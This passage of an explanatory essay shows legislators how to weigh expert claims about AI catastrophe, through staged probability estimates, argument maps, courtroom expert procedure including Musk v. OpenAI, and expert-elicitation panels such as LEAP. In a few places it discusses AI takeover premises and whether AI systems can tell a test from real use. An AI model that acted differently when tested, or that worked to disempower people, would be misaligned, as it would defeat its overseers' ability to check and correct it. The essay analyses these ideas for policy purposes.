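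Forecasters also leave out routes to the same result. Trump, for example, won enough delegates to avoid the contested convention that Silver had listed as the last stage. Carlsmith accepts that such omissions make his total a lower bound. Someone might, for instance, build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, while Soares thinks the missing routes add more.

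People are also reluctant to give extreme probabilities, even when the earlier steps justify them. Soares points out that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will drift towards 50% at every step. Whatever the subject, six steps at 50% give an overall probability of about 1.5%, and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% is between these figures, and Soares suspects that it reflects the format more than the evidence. When Soares tested himself, his quick answers to a three-premise version gave an overall probability of 77%, but his answers to all six premises gave 69%.

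Kokotajlo's answers also fit this criticism. He raised the same worry in his review, and his overall estimate of 65% is well above the 44% implied by his probabilities for the premises. The superforecasters' overall estimate was five times the product of their medians, but this is weaker evidence because the product of a group's medians can differ from the median of its members' beliefs.

Carlsmith did try a version with three premises, which also came to about 5%. This is a weak defence, because he chose the new numbers to be consistent with the old ones. His better reply is that some conclusions do depend on many things happening. If someone predicts that a person will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them, it would be a mistake not to multiply the probabilities. He thinks that nearly every realistic story of an AI takeover includes most of his premises.

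In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman makes a more practical case for estimating in stages. Businesses routinely predict how many people will become customers by estimating what share will get through each step, and he says this works much better than guessing the final figure. The comparison is limited because a business can usually measure each step on thousands of people, which nobody can do for the steps between today's AI and human disempowerment.

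Splitting can also push an estimate up. Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, gave an example in reply to a blogger who had multiplied the probabilities of five stages to get a 2.6% risk. If someone gave humanity a 99% chance of surviving superhuman AI in each of the next hundred years because 99% sounded reasonable, the implied chance of extinction would be 63%. The post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes a similar mistake with lists of alternative routes. Ten independent routes to disaster with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one happens, so an advocate can reach a high number by adding more routes.

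The fallacy is therefore a reason to distrust the product of the step estimates, but not to stop examining the premises. The simplest safeguard is to ask each expert for an overall estimate as well as one for each step. If the overall estimate differs from the product, the expert should explain which one they believe and why.

### Mapping an argument

An argument map is a diagram with the conclusion at the top, the premises below it and lines showing which claims support or oppose which others. It distinguishes premises that support the conclusion only in combination from reasons that support it independently, a difference readers can easily miss in ordinary prose. Refuting one premise in a combination removes the support the whole combination gave, but leaves the independent reasons intact.

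The best evidence that mapping improves reasoning comes from students. Simon Cullen, Adam Elga and colleagues had Princeton undergraduates practise mapping difficult texts during a twelve-week seminar. The students improved more than a comparison group on reasoning questions from the American law school entrance test. The researchers did not assign students at random, so the seminar may have attracted people who were keener to improve. More importantly for a legislature, the students spent weeks making maps, while a busy member would more likely spend ten minutes reading someone else's.

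Making a good map is slow, but Koçak and colleagues did something similar on a large scale in their podcast study. It was first released in December 2025, and the September 2026 revision covers 491 episodes. Two language models separately extracted each guest's reasoning from a summary, and a third compared the results and produced a final version that labelled every premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement.

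The researchers paired each optimistic conclusion about existential risk with each pessimistic one from a different speaker to find where the two sides disagree. In 82% of the 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions were inconsistent. The researchers then used models to identify the root disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others. Claims about causes made up 29% of the premises but about 40% of the root disagreements, and forecasts made up 11% of the premises but 26% of the root disagreements. Current facts made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the root disagreements. Values accounted for 11% of the root disagreements.

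In the comparison of LeCun and Yampolskiy, the models found seven points of conflict and traced them to three questions. Will AI improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up? Could well-behaved AI systems stop the rogue ones? Does the long history of people finding countermeasures to new technologies apply to a disaster that leaves no second chance? These are much better questions for a legislator to ask at a hearing than why one man says zero and the other says 99%. The two arguments also differ in structure. LeCun reaches his conclusion by three separate routes, while Yampolskiy's conclusion needs all of his premises, so refuting a single premise would do more damage to Yampolskiy's case.

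The study has important limits. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they compared them with summaries written by language models, not with the original conversations. They had also used the same 30 summaries to check an earlier version of the system, so this was not a fresh test. They did not check the classification of disagreements, on which the main finding depends. The models inferred around 40% of the value judgements and definitions, so a map may include claims that the speaker would reject. The guests all come from one podcast that leans technical, which may be why values seem to matter so little. By contrast, the superforecasters disagreed sharply with Carlsmith about how bad it would be if humans lost power but might survive.

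The researchers also don't try to judge whether any premise is true. A map can help a legislator decide which questions to ask, but someone still has to answer those questions.

### Questions for each premise

A legislator's staff should first ask an expert on each side whether the list of premises is fair. Carlsmith chose his six, and he belongs to the community most worried about the risk. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) uses related but different claims, including that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test that claim directly, which is harder to do with a broad premise about alignment. Staff should also ask what the speaker has left unstated, and whether the conclusion could still be true if a premise were false.

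They could then put more specific questions to the experts:

- *Timelines.* Which of the three abilities do existing systems already have? What result in the next two years would show that the forecast was wrong?
- *Incentives.* Who is paying for systems that plan and act on their own, and could narrower tools do the same work?
- *Alignment difficulty.* Which failures did developers catch before release, and which did they discover afterwards? Would a test that reassures the optimist also reassure the pessimist?
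- *High-impact failures.* What would the first serious warning look like, and who would have the legal power to act on it?
- *Disempowerment.* Which safeguards would have to fail before a very expensive accident became permanent, and are any of them independent of one another?
- *Catastrophe.* Would the expert still call it a catastrophe if everyone survived, and is that a prediction or a value judgement?

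## Hearing opposing experts before a judge

A legislator can ask an expert a good question and still not notice that the answer is evasive. Courts give the questioning to someone better placed to notice. Each side in a lawsuit hires its own experts, sees the other side's reports in advance and can question the opposing experts under oath. A lawyer who stands to lose the case has a strong incentive to look for the weakest step in the opposing argument, and has an expert to help find it.

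Hearing opposing experts suits a lay decision maker because following a criticism takes much less knowledge than thinking of it. Few jurors could work out for themselves that a drug study ignored the mothers' ages, but most can understand the problem once someone points it out. The length of an argument also matters less, because each side can concede the steps it can't successfully dispute. Some AI researchers hope to supervise advanced systems the same way, by having two of them debate in front of a human judge.

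The contest can also create disagreement. *Expert Evidence* (Saks, 2023) describes an experiment in which researchers paid 108 forensic experts to review the same case files and randomly assigned them to one side or the other. Without any prompting, the experts' views tilted towards the side that had hired them. Lawyers can also keep looking until they find an expert who agrees with them. The jury then sees one expert on each side, even if the field is split 97 to 3.

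### Brewer's objection

Jurors who hear opposing experts must decide which one to believe without being experts themselves, which Goldman calls the novice/2-expert problem. Learned Hand, later a famous American judge, had already raised this problem in 1901 as an objection to leaving such disputes to juries.

The legal philosopher Scott Brewer developed this into a full argument in *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* (1998). He considers four ways for a non-expert to choose between two scientists. Non-experts can assess the science themselves, but they lack the training. They can check whether each expert reasons consistently, but competent experts on both sides usually do. They can compare credentials, but these are often equal because each side can find a professor. They can judge demeanour, but a confident manner is a poor guide to the truth. If none of these methods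 separates the experts, Brewer calls the choice epistemically arbitrary, meaning that jurors may have reasons for it, but those reasons don't reliably indicate which expert is right.

Ordinary due process entitles people to notice, a hearing and an impartial judge before a court takes away their money or liberty. Brewer thinks they are also entitled to *intellectual due process*, which requires whoever decides the case to understand the scientific evidence well enough to have good reasons for the decision. A court could fail to meet this requirement even if it followed every procedural rule.

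His solution is for one person to wear "two hats", with both the legal authority to decide and training in the relevant science. Dillon (2018), in *Expertise on Trial*, considers this unworkable because courts hear evidence on subjects from epidemiology to civil engineering, and no judge can master them all. He would instead give the federal courts an office of scientists who could decide scientific questions before trial and testify during it. That would make the court more competent, but somebody would have to choose the scientists, and in the AI dispute, choosing them from one of the two clusters in Field's survey could decide the outcome in advance.

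Brewer's argument is convincing when the experts are closely matched, but often they are not. One expert may have left out a study and have no answer when the other side produces it. Goldman's evidence about interests and track records also gives a novice more grounds for choosing than Brewer's list does. Jurors who can't choose can use the burden of proof to decide. But jurors who prefer one expert only because they like them better may not realise that they have no good basis for choosing.

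### What a judge lets the jury hear

American judges screen expert evidence before a jury hears it. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court rejected an early lie detector because the method had not gained general acceptance in its field. Other courts mostly ignored this test for decades. Its weakness is that the result depends on who counts as part of the field. Saks gives the example of voiceprints, a technique for identifying speakers from recordings. Judges always admitted the evidence when they consulted only voiceprint examiners, and always excluded it when they also heard from acoustical engineers, linguists and statisticians. A judge who applied the test to the case for AI catastrophe would also have to choose which experts to count.

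The Supreme Court dropped the *Frye* test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning sickness drug had caused birth defects. It told judges to decide for themselves whether expert testimony is reliable, and suggested four factors: whether anyone can test the claim and has done so, the method's error rate, peer review and publication, and acceptance among scientists. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains the requirements. Since an amendment in December 2023, the party calling a qualified expert must show that, more likely than not:

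- the expert's knowledge will help the jury to understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- reliable principles and methods produced it;
- the expert's opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The earlier version had almost the same list, but many judges had left it to the jury to weigh thin data or a badly applied method. The amendment therefore states who has to prove these points and to what standard. It is also meant to stop experts from claiming more than their methods can support.

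In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician who had smoked blamed his lung cancer on industrial chemicals called PCBs. His experts relied partly on studies of mice. The other side pointed out that the mice were infants, had received massive doses and had developed a different kind of cancer. The trial judge excluded the testimony, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision. A non-specialist can see why those studies were weak evidence about an adult electrician, although finding the problem probably took training.

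Other flaws are harder to explain. In *Trials & tribulations*, the philosopher Haack (2003) accepts that a sensible layperson can spot a confused or dishonest witness and grasp why a trial should be double-blind, but doubts that the same person would notice a subtle interfering factor that an experimenter failed to control for, or know which journals to trust. She also thinks no legal formula could separate reliable from unreliable testimony. *Daubert* drew on Karl Popper's idea that a scientific claim must be open to refutation, but a refutable claim can still be false. Later rulings made the four factors optional, which left judges with wide discretion and little guidance. When *Daubert* returned to a lower court, Judge Alex Kozinski complained that he and his colleagues were largely untrained in science and no match for the witnesses they had to assess.

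Screening therefore moves Brewer's problem from the jury to the judge. It still helps, because a judge can read arguments from both sides, spend weeks on them and publish reasons that a higher court can review.

### Experts chosen by the court

Rule 706 lets a federal judge appoint an expert whom neither side has hired. The judge first asks the parties to object or suggest names, then gives the expert written instructions. The expert reports any findings to both sides, and each side may question the expert before and during the trial. The parties can still call their own witnesses. According to Saks, the rule's drafters expected its mere existence to have a sobering effect on hired experts.

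The best-known example comes from the lawsuits over silicone breast implants. Thousands of women claimed that their implants had given them diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. In 1996 Sam Pointer, the Alabama judge coordinating the federal cases, appointed an immunologist, an epidemiologist, a toxicologist and a rheumatologist. The four reviewed the research and answered questions from both sides' lawyers. In late 1998 they reported that the evidence did not show that implants caused these diseases, and a committee of the Institute of Medicine reached a similar conclusion in 1999.

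The agreement between the two groups suggests that the panel was accurate, but the panel was slow. By the time it reported, juries had awarded some women millions of dollars and Dow Corning, a leading manufacturer, had filed for bankruptcy. Neutrality was also hard to guarantee. The women's lawyers discovered that one panel member had financial dealings with another manufacturer while he was serving, but Judge Pointer kept him on.

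Judges seldom use the rule that lets them appoint an expert. In a survey that the Federal Judicial Center published in 1993, about four in five federal judges said they had never done so. The judges who had appointed one said the outcome almost always agreed with the expert's advice. The experts may have been right, but this also means that choosing the expert comes close to deciding the case.

A panel on severe AI risk would be harder to set up than Judge Pointer's. He could find good immunologists who had never taken a position on implants, and the panel had studies of thousands of women to review. Most people who know the arguments about AI catastrophe already have an opinion on them, and no comparable data exist. A court would do better to ask such a panel a narrower question, such as whether current AI systems can tell a test from real use.

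### Opposing experts in the same room

In an ordinary trial, a jury may hear the two sides' experts a week apart and never see them talk to each other. Australian courts and tribunals developed an alternative called *concurrent evidence*, or informally "hot-tubbing". Once the experts have exchanged reports, they meet without the lawyers and write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they dispute and why. At trial they take the oath together. The judge then goes through the disputed points in order, asks each expert for a view, and invites the others to respond and ask questions. The lawyers ask their questions afterwards. English civil courts have allowed the procedure since 2013.

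Hearing opposing experts together helps a judge assess a long argument. Their joint statement shows which steps are in dispute, and an expert who dodges a question has to do so in front of a colleague who knows the answer. Experts may also exaggerate less in front of a colleague than in front of a lawyer.

The Australian law professor Gary Edmond argues that supporters idealise how scientists behave once lawyers step back. A fluent or senior expert can dominate the discussion. Experts from the same discipline may also quickly agree on an assumption that outsiders would challenge, and the judge then hears no more about it. This is a particular worry in AI, where two researchers who disagree about the probability of catastrophe may still share premises that other scientists reject.

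### Kantrowitz's science court

In 1967, Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who ran an industrial research laboratory, first proposed that government hold adversarial hearings on scientific disputes, an idea that became known as the science court. A task force he chaired worked out the details in 1976. A government agency with a decision to make would choose a disputed scientific question. Advocates for each side would list their factual claims, and their opponents would accept or challenge each one. The court would publish the claims everyone accepted. The advocates would then cross-examine each other on the rest before a panel of judges, who would be scientists from neighbouring fields with no stake in the dispute. The judges would report what they thought the facts were and how certain they were, but would not recommend a policy.

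Much of Kantrowitz's proposal is attractive. His judges would have had enough scientific training to answer much of Brewer's objection, and they would have come from outside the community whose claims they were judging. Elected officials would still have made the final decision.

The science court came closest to a real test in Minnesota in the late 1970s, when farmers were fighting a high-voltage power line across their land. Governor Rudy Perpich offered them a science court on the line's health and safety effects. But the farmers also wanted to argue about whether anyone needed the line and whether the state should have let the power companies take their land. The two sides never agreed on terms, and the hearing did not take place. The physicist Barry Casper and the political scientist Paul Wellstone, who studied the dispute, criticized the idea.

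The Minnesota case revealed two weaknesses in the science court. Nobody had to take part, so a side that expected to lose or disliked the question could refuse. The choice of question was also political. Even if the facts are the same, asking whether a power line has harmed anyone favours the company, while asking whether the company has shown that the line is safe favours the farmers. A science court on AI would face this choice immediately, and it would have to leave out Carlsmith's last premise because that premise is largely ethical.

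### Musk v. OpenAI

In the spring of 2026, a federal court in Oakland, California, nearly heard expert evidence about human extinction. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million. In 2024 he sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, accusing them of abandoning its charitable mission and profiting from the change. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's lawyers answered that he had given the money without conditions, that he had supported creating a for-profit arm, and that he was trying to hurt a competitor of his own AI company, xAI.

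Musk's lawyers called Stuart Russell, the textbook author who had argued with LeCun about switching machines off. They wanted him to explain why it mattered whether a company building such a technology was pursuing profit. US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) lists the four opinions he offered:

1. AI is a powerful and transformative technology.
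2. Without more investment and a better understanding of how to control it, AI presents substantial risks of misuse, malfunction and wider effects on society.
3. Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks, despite the risks.
4. If nobody adequately addresses the risks, they could become catastrophic.

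OpenAI asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to exclude Russell altogether. Its lawyers called him a "prominent AI doomer", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*, although Altman had signed the same 2023 statement on extinction risk as Russell. Lawyers have just as strong a motive to attack the other side's case when their client has publicly agreed with part of it.

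Local News Matters reported that at a hearing in March, OpenAI's lawyer claimed Russell had put the existential risk at 1 to 3% a year over ten years without scientific basis. The lawyer added that such testimony might make jurors fear for their families. Musk's side replied that Russell had cited industry leaders' estimates only to show that a risk existed.

Gonzalez Rogers admitted the first three opinions because she found that they were relevant to Musk's case and that Russell, who had studied AI for nearly fifty years, was qualified to give them. She excluded the opinion about catastrophe partly because Musk's lawyers had confirmed that Russell did not adopt the extinction probabilities as his own, and an expert may not simply repeat what other people have said outside court. She also applied Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially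 outweighs its value. In her view, unsupported probabilities of extinction created that danger.

The argument resumed on 30 April, before Russell testified. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo had prepared a slide that mentioned catastrophic risk, and he argued that the judge had barred only numerical estimates. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she replied that Russell could not discuss a catastrophic or extinction event, because the trial was about breach of charitable trust, not AI safety.

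These rulings were about what this jury needed to hear and how Musk's lawyers could prove it. The judge did not find that the risk of extinction was unreal or negligible. In NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026), she says "There are risks, sure" and adds that a federal court may one day hold a trial about them. NTD also quotes her as saying that Russell could testify to "the risks I've found credible". That sounds more like a finding, but NTD gets her name wrong elsewhere in the article, so the quote may not be exact. Her written order shows only that she thought Russell was qualified and that three of his opinions could help the jury. Her decision to admit those three and exclude a fourth does not show whether any of them is true.

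Even in a trial about AI safety, a judge might exclude an estimate of the probability of extinction under Rule 702. Russell could have avoided the hearsay problem by giving his own estimate. But he would have had to show that he reached it by a reliable method, and nobody knows the error rate of any method for predicting human extinction.

Russell testified on 4 May about discrimination, job losses, misinformation and chatbot users who spiral into psychosis, according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*. He also told the jury that whichever company developed AGI first would have a very big advantage. OpenAI's lawyers objected to parts of his testimony as speculative or outside the scope of the case, and the judge sustained several objections, according to AI Law Wiki's *News-May-04-2026* (2026). Under cross-examination, he acknowledged that each AI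 company feels it has to be in the race.

The jurors heard about extinction anyway, because Musk had told them in his own testimony the week before that AI "could kill us all" (Fortune, 2026). He was describing the fears that had led him to start OpenAI, so he did not have to meet the requirements for an expert. The jurors therefore heard the claim from a man who was suing one AI company and owned another, while the judge had forbidden the professor to discuss it. Three of the experts OpenAI had lined up were to testify about nonprofits, some of them in reply to another of Musk's experts (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026).

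On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case. Musk said he would appeal. Neither she nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments. Courts usually stop once they have found enough to settle the dispute, so lawsuits are an unreliable way for the public to get an answer to a scientific question.

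### What a legislative committee could copy

Committee hearings resemble trials, with witnesses, questions and sometimes an oath, but they lack most of what makes cross-examination useful. In the US House of Representatives, the majority party chooses most of the witnesses, and members usually get five minutes each to question them. That is barely enough time to ask a technical question and follow up on an evasive answer. Witnesses normally have no right to question one another. If the committee invites only one side, the hearing may go smoothly, but Saks warns that the absence of disagreement makes the issue look uncontested.

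Concurrent evidence would be the easiest procedure to borrow. Before a hearing on AI risk, the committee could ask two or three experts who disagree, including at least one from outside AI safety, to write a joint statement on each of Carlsmith's premises. At the hearing, the chair could skip the points they all accept and have the experts question one another about the rest. House rules already let a committee set aside up to an hour for extended questioning, including by staff, so a staff lawyer or scientist who had prepared could follow up on the answers.

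A committee could adopt the judge's objection to second-hand numbers. A witness who mentions a 10% chance of extinction should have to say whether that is their own estimate, how they reached it, and how they would answer a colleague who puts it at 0.1%. The committee doesn't need a rule that excludes weak evidence, and it would be unwise to copy the ruling on catastrophe, since legislators can act even on small risks.

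Committees could also appoint a small panel from neighbouring fields, as Judge Pointer did, if the question is narrow and they can wait for the answer. A judge's duty to decide and give reasons would be harder to copy, because a committee hearing can end without a ruling on who was right, and members can vote without explaining which expert they believed. A committee could adopt a rule that it must state in its final report which side it found more convincing on each disputed premise, and why. Experts on both sides could then tell the members which of their reasons were bad, although the rule would not make the members any better at science.

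## Collecting expert estimates under fixed rules

A committee usually hears only a few witnesses, and the most persuasive one may not be the best informed. Structured expert elicitation makes persuasiveness matter much less. The organisers put the same questions to many experts, record each answer as a number, and combine the numbers by a method they chose in advance, so speaking well gives an expert no extra weight. The method also avoids the second-hand figures that caused trouble in *Musk v. OpenAI*, because all the experts give their own.

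Combining estimates can also cancel some of the experts' mistakes. Suppose the true value is 22, and one expert says 10 while another says 30. They are wrong by 12 and 8, but their average of 20 is wrong by only 2. Averaging helps here because the experts err in opposite directions. If they shared a mistaken assumption and said 28 and 30, it would barely help. No rule for combining answers can make up for the assumptions shared by a panel drawn from one insider community.

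### The Delphi method

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method at RAND, an American research organisation, in the early 1950s. In an early experiment, they asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. By the fifth questionnaire, the highest answer was about twice the lowest.

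A Delphi study usually goes like this:

1. The organisers recruit experts and write the questions.
2. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons.
3. The organisers show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names.
4. Each expert answers again and may keep or change the first answer.
5. The organisers repeat this for a fixed number of rounds, or until the answers settle, and report the middle and the spread.

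Because nobody knows who gave which answer, a junior researcher can contradict a Nobel laureate without embarrassment. Experts who misread a question can also find out and correct themselves. However, people may move their estimates towards the middle simply because it is the middle. The RAND experts' estimates ended up much closer together, but nobody ever learned whether they were right.

### The IDEA protocol

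IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Researchers in Australia developed it in the 2010s, and it differs from a classic Delphi study mainly in letting the experts talk to one another.

Experts first *investigate* the question and privately give four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the first two. Asking for the extremes first is meant to stop people from fixing on a best guess and then adding a little on each side. The experts then see one another's anonymous answers and *discuss* them with a facilitator, who asks what evidence supports the high and low answers and whether everyone understood the question the same way. They don't have to agree. Each expert then privately makes a second *estimate*, and the organisers *aggregate* these, usually by averaging them.

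Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol in 2018 with 76 participants, who predicted 14 future events and measurements on the Great Barrier Reef. The group averages were almost always more accurate than individual participants' estimates, and discussion improved the estimates further. Unlike forecasts of human extinction, these predictions could be checked within months and concerned a subject with a long record of measurements.

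### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and IDEA studies usually give every expert the same weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke thought that an expert's weight should depend on performance. His *classical model*, set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), tests experts on seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know.

For each question, an expert gives three values that the true answer has, in the expert's judgment, a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. With 20 seed questions, the expected counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1.

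The calibration score measures how far an expert's results depart from this pattern. Let sᵢ be the share of true answers that fell in bin i, pᵢ the share that should have fallen there, and N the number of seed questions:

T = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

C = the probability that a chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom is at least T

C is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do this badly, or worse, through bad luck.

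| Expert | True answers in the four bins | T | Calibration score C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One more surprise at each end | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 1.8 | 0.62 |
| Two more surprises at each end | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 6.1 | 0.10 |
| Expert B | 6, 4, 4, 6 | 30 | 0.0000014 |

For Expert B, the sum is 0.6 × ln(0.30/0.05) + 0.4 × ln(0.20/0.45), or about 0.75, and multiplying by 40 gives 30. B was badly overconfident, because the truth fell outside B's 90% ranges 12 times in 20, when it should have done so about twice.

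An expert could be perfectly calibrated and still be useless, by giving enormous ranges. Cooke therefore adds an information score, which rewards narrow ones. For each question, the organisers take the full range of values that the experts gave, extend it by 10% at each end, and work out what share rᵢ of it each of an expert's bins covers:

information = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ), averaged over the questions

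weight = C × information if C reaches a chosen cutoff, and 0 if it does not

Suppose the range runs from 0 to 100. Expert A answers 10, 50 and 90, which gives an information score of 0.04. Expert B answers 40, 50 and 60, which gives 1.15. If these answers are typical, B is about 30 times as informative, but A's calibration score is over 700,000 times as high. A therefore gets more than 20,000 times B's weight, even without a cutoff. The organisers scale the weights to add up to one, then use them to average the experts' probability distributions.

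### Performance weights or equal weights

The fairest test of these weights is cross-validation, in which researchers set the weights using some of the seed questions and check the result on the others. In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen did this for 14 studies, leaving out one question at a time. Performance weights beat equal weights in only nine. Cooke objected that leaving out a question biases the test, because it raises the weight of the experts who got that question badly wrong.

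In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke tried a different split, setting the weights with 80% of the seed questions in each of 33 studies and testing them on the remaining 20%. Performance weights did better in 26 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good.

However, the performance-weighted forecasts won on a score that multiplies calibration by information. They were about twice as informative as the equally weighted forecasts, but less well calibrated. A critic can fairly reply that a narrower range is a doubtful benefit if the truth falls outside it more often, especially for a legislator worried about rare disasters. Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe had already argued in 2015 that only controlled experiments could show whether unequal weights are worth the trouble.

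Equal weights are also easier to defend in public, because weighting experts by performance gives whoever picks the seed questions a lot of influence over whose opinion counts. For AI catastrophe, there are no closely comparable questions to pick. Organisers could test experts on next year's AI capabilities, but as with any short-term track record, accuracy on those questions may not carry over to catastrophe.

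### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The largest continuing effort of this kind on AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, chosen as the kind of people policymakers would be likely to consult. The panel has 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. They answer a new survey every month and explain their answers in writing. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The institute reports each group's median, without weighting anyone by past accuracy.

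The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts from a survey that closed in May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happens, an even chance that it happens by 2050. Experts also expected AI to have a somewhat larger effect on society than they had expected nine months earlier.

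The next survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, closed on 10 June and covered risks. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. The institute also asked about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. Experts answered this question once assuming that AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant (slow progress) and once assuming that it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks (rapid progress). A later survey, reported in the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, used the same scenarios for questions about benefits.

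| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| The same, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

The panel expects rapid AI progress to bring both more danger and longer lives, so a legislator who saw only the first three rows would want to slow AI down, while one who saw only the last two would want to speed it up. The gap between the columns also doesn't cleanly measure the effect of speed, because a world where AI advances quickly may differ from a slower one in other ways.

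The medians don't show how much the forecasts vary, both because experts disagree with one another and because each expert is unsure. The total variance is the variance of the experts' central forecasts plus the average variance within each expert's own forecast. If one expert expects 10 and another 30, and each has a standard deviation of 10, each source contributes 100, or half of the total. Murphy and colleagues found almost the same split in LEAP's first three surveys, with 51% of the variation from disagreement and 49% from the experts' own uncertainty. Even if a hearing got all the experts to agree on their central forecasts, about half of the variation would remain.

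### The wording error

A legislator who wanted to combine the two columns of catastrophe forecasts into one overall probability would need to know how likely each scenario is. LEAP's original report seemed to provide this. It gave the average expert's probability as 23% for rapid progress by 2030 and 28% for slow progress, with the rest for a moderate scenario.

But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened, not how probable each scenario was. Two experts with very different beliefs could both reasonably answer 23% for "rapid". One might be certain that the evidence will be mixed and that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". The other might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will choose it, and otherwise expect nobody to.

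Two critics pointed this out on an online forum in November 2025, and the institute had corrected the report by early December. It had a sensible reason for the odd wording, since it can count the panel's votes in 2030 but nobody can objectively score a forecast about which scenario came true. However, the correction could not fix the answers already collected. One superforecaster who took part said he had misread the question, and others probably had too, so it is unclear what the 23% measures.

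This question was one of 18, and the mistake doesn't affect the others. But wording can greatly affect estimates in this field. In a survey the same institute published in 2023, respondents who answered in percentages gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. When respondents were asked to answer in the form "1 in X" and given examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million. Definitions can also be inconsistent. The main text of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on timelines compares AGI with a worker at the 90th percentile of each occupation, while a footnote compares it with the top human performance.

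### The MIT ratings of 24 AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT study in which experts could not agree on their top concerns, used the Delphi method. In September 2025, participants considered the harm each risk might cause over the next five years and divided 100 percentage points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. In October they saw the spread of answers and other participants' anonymous reasons, and could revise their own answers. They repeated this step in November. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

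On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before. The highest estimates were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. Both estimates fell to 12% if companies and governments made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, but none of the 24 estimates fell below 5%.

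These numbers are alarming, but "catastrophic" has a broad definition here. It could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion in losses. An expert who expected an expensive cyberattack and one who expected a pandemic could have put their points in the same box.

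The results also depend on how the estimates are combined. If nine experts say 2% and one says 80%, the mean is 9.8% and the median is 2%. The MIT study reports means, while LEAP reports medians. The MIT experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe.

The choice of experts probably raised the figures too, because people who have spent years on a danger tend to think it is serious. The researchers recruited AI risk specialists, some of whom had nominated themselves through a public form, and asked them to rate only the risks they said they knew about. By comparison, LEAP's answers imply a roughly 15% chance that an AI event will kill 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2031. The MIT panel's figure for dangerous capabilities alone was higher, although it included harms to democracy and privacy that LEAP left out.

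MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for the public, says that most risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The full paper more cautiously calls 10% a reference level for comparing the risks and notes that small changes to the definitions could move some of them across it. A legislator can use the study to see which risks specialists worry about most, but its 21.5% figure is not a measured frequency.

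The experts agreed more about who is responsible. They mostly named the developers of general-purpose AI and governments, regulators and standards bodies, and they rated users and the public as the most vulnerable. But who should act is partly a question of values, on which experts have no special authority.

### Where economists disagree

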